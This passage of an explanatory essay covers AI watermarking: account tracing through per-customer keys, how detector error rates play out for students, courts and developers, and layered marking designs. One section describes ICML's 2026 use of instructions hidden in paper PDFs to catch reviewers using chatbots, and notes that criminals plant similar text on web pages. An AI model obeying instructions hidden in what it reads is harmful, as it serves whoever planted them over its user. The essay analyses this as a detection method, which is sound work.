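Checking one picture tells a viewer little about the person who made it, but checking many can reveal far more. This is especially true if the payload includes an account number, because anyone who can read the number can connect all the content that carries it. IPTC quotes a measure in the European Code that would have companies include any additional information from the watermark or metadata in a detector's result. Under such a rule, every user of the detector would see whatever a company puts in the payload.

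A watermark can be used to track accounts even if it leaves out the account number. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested twelve watermarks that record only that AI made the content, nine for text and three for images. They gave each of up to 16 accounts its own key. Somebody with all the keys can run the detector with each one and pick the account whose key fits best. This method identified the right account for at least 96 percent of outputs with every watermark.

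Outsiders without keys or a detector can sometimes link outputs to accounts too. The researchers trained a classifier on 4,000 outputs from each of 16 accounts, labeled by account, then tested it on new outputs. It picked the right account 73 percent of the time for a text watermark and 91 percent for an image watermark, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. When all the accounts shared a key or had no watermark, it did about as well as guessing. The accounts had all used the same prompts, so the classifier was identifying them by their watermarks.

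Few people have published 4,000 AI-written texts under a known name, and with 100 texts per account the classifier was right only 11 percent of the time. The text watermark also depended on only one preceding word, which probably makes it unusually easy to learn. In another test, the classifier had to pick out the texts of one account among 16. It recognised all 100 of the target's texts but also attributed 48 of the other accounts' 1,500 texts to the target. At that error rate, if one anonymous post in 1,000 came from the target, there would be about 32 false matches for each correct one.

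If a provider gives each of a million customers a separate key and accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent per key, an unmarked text would match about 10,000 keys by chance. To trace texts to individuals, the provider would need a much stricter threshold and therefore much longer texts. This makes mass surveillance through text watermarks harder than it would seem from the 96 percent figure, but it does little to protect someone an authority already suspects, because the authority needs to try only one key.

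AI companies already log who requested what. Aremu and colleagues argue that watermarks differ because they remain in the content after publication, while the logs stay with the company. An authority that obtained the watermark keys for one investigation could go on identifying the same accounts' posts for years.

Giving each customer a separate key helps people who investigate abuse but not viewers, since one key shared by all customers is enough to show that AI was involved. Aremu and colleagues suggest sharing keys, replacing them regularly, and strictly limiting access to the detector and to the list that connects keys to accounts, but they did not test these measures. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their text marks don't identify users. Outsiders could partly test this claim by training a classifier to tell apart text from several accounts. Success would suggest that the accounts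 have different keys, but failure would prove little, since some watermarks may leave no pattern that a classifier can learn.

### What one error rate means for four people

On 200-token passages about psychology, OpenAI's detector finds about 80 percent of marked text at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. Suppose someone runs a detector with those error rates on 1,000 passages.

| | If 100 passages are marked | If 10 passages are marked |
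|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 8 |
| False flags | 9 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are false | 10% | 55% |
| Marked passages that the detector misses | 20 | 2 |
| Share of unflagged passages that are marked | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The columns differ only in the share of marked text, which the person reading the result usually doesn't know. The Decoder (2024) raised the same issue about the watermark that OpenAI held back, which had a low false positive rate for a single text but would still make errors across large volumes.

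Either column is good enough for a curious reader. If she reads a falsely flagged article a little more sceptically, she loses almost nothing. The unflagged articles are more likely to mislead her, because the 2.2 percent includes only text with this company's mark, not text written by other AI models.

The second column should worry students. If a university checks 1,000 essays and ten students used the chatbot, more than half of the students it accuses are innocent. Even a correct flag doesn't show cheating, and Xiang Li, who co-wrote textGrain, told 樊 that a watermark can serve only as a lead. A university could reduce false accusations by acting only when the detector flags two essays by the same student. On average it would then catch 6.4 of the ten and wrongly accuse 0.1 of the other 990, if the errors on the two essays are independent. They might not be if the student reuses a passage.

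A developer who filters training data can use a looser threshold. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of the same width, accepting a false positive rate of 5 percent would raise the share of marked passages caught from 80 to about 94 percent.

A court should move the threshold the other way. Under the same assumption, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would reduce detection to about 53 percent, and a rate of one in a million would reduce it to about 6 percent. To still detect 80 percent at one in a million, the detector would need about three times as much text, or around 600 tokens. The 600-token estimate is probably too low, because the same calculation gives 98 percent detection for 400-token passages at a 1 percent false positive rate, while OpenAI reported about 95 percent.

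The court also has to ask how the accused came to its attention. A flag is much stronger evidence when other evidence had already pointed to the author and the investigator tested only that one text than when it turned up in a scan of texts by 1,000 strangers. No threshold protects against forgery, so the court would also need evidence on whether the flag resulted from forgery.

One published detector can serve all four if it returns a score or a p-value instead of "detected" or "not detected", because each user could then apply a threshold that fits their decision. But a detailed score gives attackers better feedback, so approved users might get the number while the public gets only a yes or no.

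### Marks added by the party that wants to check

In the table, the party that adds the mark often has little to gain from it. Liu and colleagues think this is why no company except Google had deployed text watermarks when they wrote their paper in 2025. They identify four barriers: customers may leave for a rival that adds no mark, there is no agreement on who should control the detector, people can remove the marks, and a mark does not reflect the effort a person put into the text. They see incentives as the main problem and think regulation alone will not produce widespread adoption. They recommend narrow uses in which the party that adds the mark also benefits from it.

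Besides filtering training data, a mark can serve customers who ask for it. Liu and colleagues imagine a university that has an AI company summarise restricted documents, with a hidden mark in each summary identifying the document and the reader. If a summary leaks, the university can trace it. The university holds the key and needs no public detector. Because it wants the mark, it has no reason to switch to a company that doesn't offer one.

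They compare this with songs from Apple's iTunes Store. Until 2007, Apple encrypted the songs so that they played only on its own devices. By 2009 it had removed the encryption from the whole catalogue but still put the buyer's details in every file. Customers accepted this because the songs were cheap, easy to buy and now playable anywhere. The comparison works for a customer who wants marked summaries, but less well for a chatbot user, who gets nothing in exchange for the mark.

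One original suggestion is for the party that wants to check for AI use to put a mark in the input. A teacher or conference organiser hides an instruction in a document, for instance in white text on a white background. Readers don't see it, but a chatbot that receives the file may follow it. In one version, the instruction asks for as many words as possible that begin with certain letters, and the checker later counts those letters.

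In 2026, reviewers for ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, worked under one of two policies. One allowed them to use a chatbot to understand papers and polish their reviews, and the other banned chatbots entirely. ICML applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference's own account, explain how the check worked:

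1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a chatbot to include both in its review.
3. They searched the finished reviews for the two phrases that belonged to each paper.
4. A person examined every match, in case a reviewer had merely pointed out the hidden text.

ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use chatbots. It deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because the authors' designated reviewer was among the 506. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

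The penalty was severe, so the false positive rate had to be tiny. Vishisht Rao and colleagues had proposed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), which warns that flagging every review with the hidden phrase could catch an honest reviewer who happens to use many phrases from the dictionary. Choosing the phrases at random lets the organisers calculate this risk. A review that naturally contained 20 of the phrases would contain 190 of the roughly 14 billion possible pairs, so its chance of matching by accident is about one in 76 million. The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of the total, so there were about 80,000 reviews. With a one-in-76-million chance for each, ICML should expect about 0.001 accidental matches. A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would have flagged about 800 reviews even if nobody had cheated.

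This evidence also fits the rule better than a chatbot company's watermark would. The hidden phrases show that someone gave the paper itself to a chatbot and used the result, which is very close to what the reviewers had promised not to do. A watermark would show only that some of the review's wording probably came from a chatbot, perhaps because the reviewer had asked it to correct the grammar. There is also little risk of forgery, because an outsider would have to get into a reviewer's conference account to plant the phrases.

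Hidden instructions catch only careless reviewers. Most chatbots followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time in ICML's tests, but a reviewer could find the hidden text, copy out only the visible text or rewrite the answer. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Huang and colleagues use the case to argue for cryptographic marks, since hidden instructions don't last once people know about them. They are right about that, but the method may still be good enough for a conference that wants to discourage misuse this year.

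Liu and colleagues believe that chatbot companies will support such marks, because a model that follows instructions better also adds the mark more reliably. This is the weakest part of their argument. A chatbot that follows hidden text in a conference paper will also follow hidden text that a criminal puts on a web page, so its developer has good reason to train it to ignore both. Companies would then have to make their chatbots recognise an agreed pattern, much as photocopiers recognise the small circles on banknotes. Liu and colleagues suggest this too, but it requires AI companies to cooperate, which hidden instructions were supposed to make unnecessary.

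The party that adds the mark also has to be trustworthy. Liu and colleagues advise against letting authors hide instructions in their own papers, because an author could use one to discredit a negative review. They see no such conflict for teachers who hide instructions in homework assignments. But a screen reader may read hidden white text aloud, and a blind student could follow the instruction in good faith. Teachers should choose phrases that no student would think the assignment required, and should ask students before accusing them.

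### Liu and colleagues' argument and the 2026 mandates

European law has led to more text watermarking than the argument about incentives would suggest, as the headline of Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) indicates. Incentives still influenced what the companies built. OpenAI limited default marking to users in the EU, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives ordinary readers access to its text detectors. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that gain little when anyone reads their marks.

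There is less evidence about whether customers will leave, since the shift to unapproved AI tools that ACS reported is only a Gartner forecast. The July 2026 version of Liu and colleagues' paper no longer lists weak robustness among the main barriers in its summary. That seems right for narrow uses, since a teacher may not mind if a student rewrites an answer so thoroughly that the mark disappears. But OpenAI's results on edited content suggest that robustness is still a serious barrier for the public marking that the law requires.

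Liu and colleagues take the case for mandates seriously. Supporters compare watermarks to seat belts and argue that deepfakes and disinformation spread their harm across so many people that no single company or customer has a reason to pay for prevention. Liu and colleagues reply that laws move slowly and differ between countries, and that a universal mark gives evaders a single target. That reply doesn't help a viewer who comes across a fake video of a bombing, because no conference organiser or teacher stands between the viewer and the deceiver, and nobody had a chance to mark the input. Narrow marks work where somebody controls the document and wants to check the result, so mandates are most useful in cases like this one, where nobody does.

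### Separate layers with separate keys

Images from OpenAI carry both signed metadata and a watermark. Both serve viewers, and the watermark is a backup in case the metadata fails. A builder can also give different groups their own layers, so that a choice made for one group doesn't restrict the others.

| Layer | What it records | Who holds the key | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public watermark | This company's AI was involved | The AI company, with one key for all customers | Anyone |
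| Private watermark | The same, under a second key | The AI company | The company itself, and an auditor or court when somebody disputes a public result |
| Signed record | The file's history and, if the creator wishes, a name | The camera or software maker, and the creator | Anyone who has the file with its record intact |
| Document mark | Which paper, assignment or confidential copy the text came from | The conference, teacher or owner | That party alone |

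With this arrangement, an illustrator who uses an AI tool could sign her name or leave it off without affecting the warning to viewers. A forger who could imitate the public watermark would still fail the private test. The AI company could use the private key with a loose threshold to filter its training data, and an expert could use the same key with a strict threshold in court. The public watermark could not be used to track a particular customer, because all customers would share its key.

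Pictures have room for several marks, but text has much less. Suppose the public and private keys each controlled half of the words in a 200-token passage. With the bell curves from the earlier example, the public detector would find about 47 percent of marked passages at a 1 percent false positive rate, instead of 80 percent. The provider would find more by testing for both keys, so protecting against forgery would mostly reduce what ordinary readers can detect. A provider could let both keys influence every word, but the keys would then share the same limited freedom in word choice.

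More layers also mean more chances for the results to conflict, as when a picture has both a valid camera record and an AI watermark. Ko and Kim's two kinds of check offer a sensible model, because users can see whether a result comes from the quick test or the strict one. The European Code already calls for detectors to indicate, where feasible, which layer they found, and detectors could also state what that layer can prove. If they reported only "AI", the layers would be of little use to the person accused.

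Somebody also has to pay for each layer. The law now fines companies that leave out the public layer, which gives them a reason to pay for it. AI companies have their own reasons to keep a private key, and conferences have theirs to mark their papers. Creators have to look after their signed records themselves, and platforms have little to gain from preserving a photographer's name. None of the four layers would show whose work a model had learned from.
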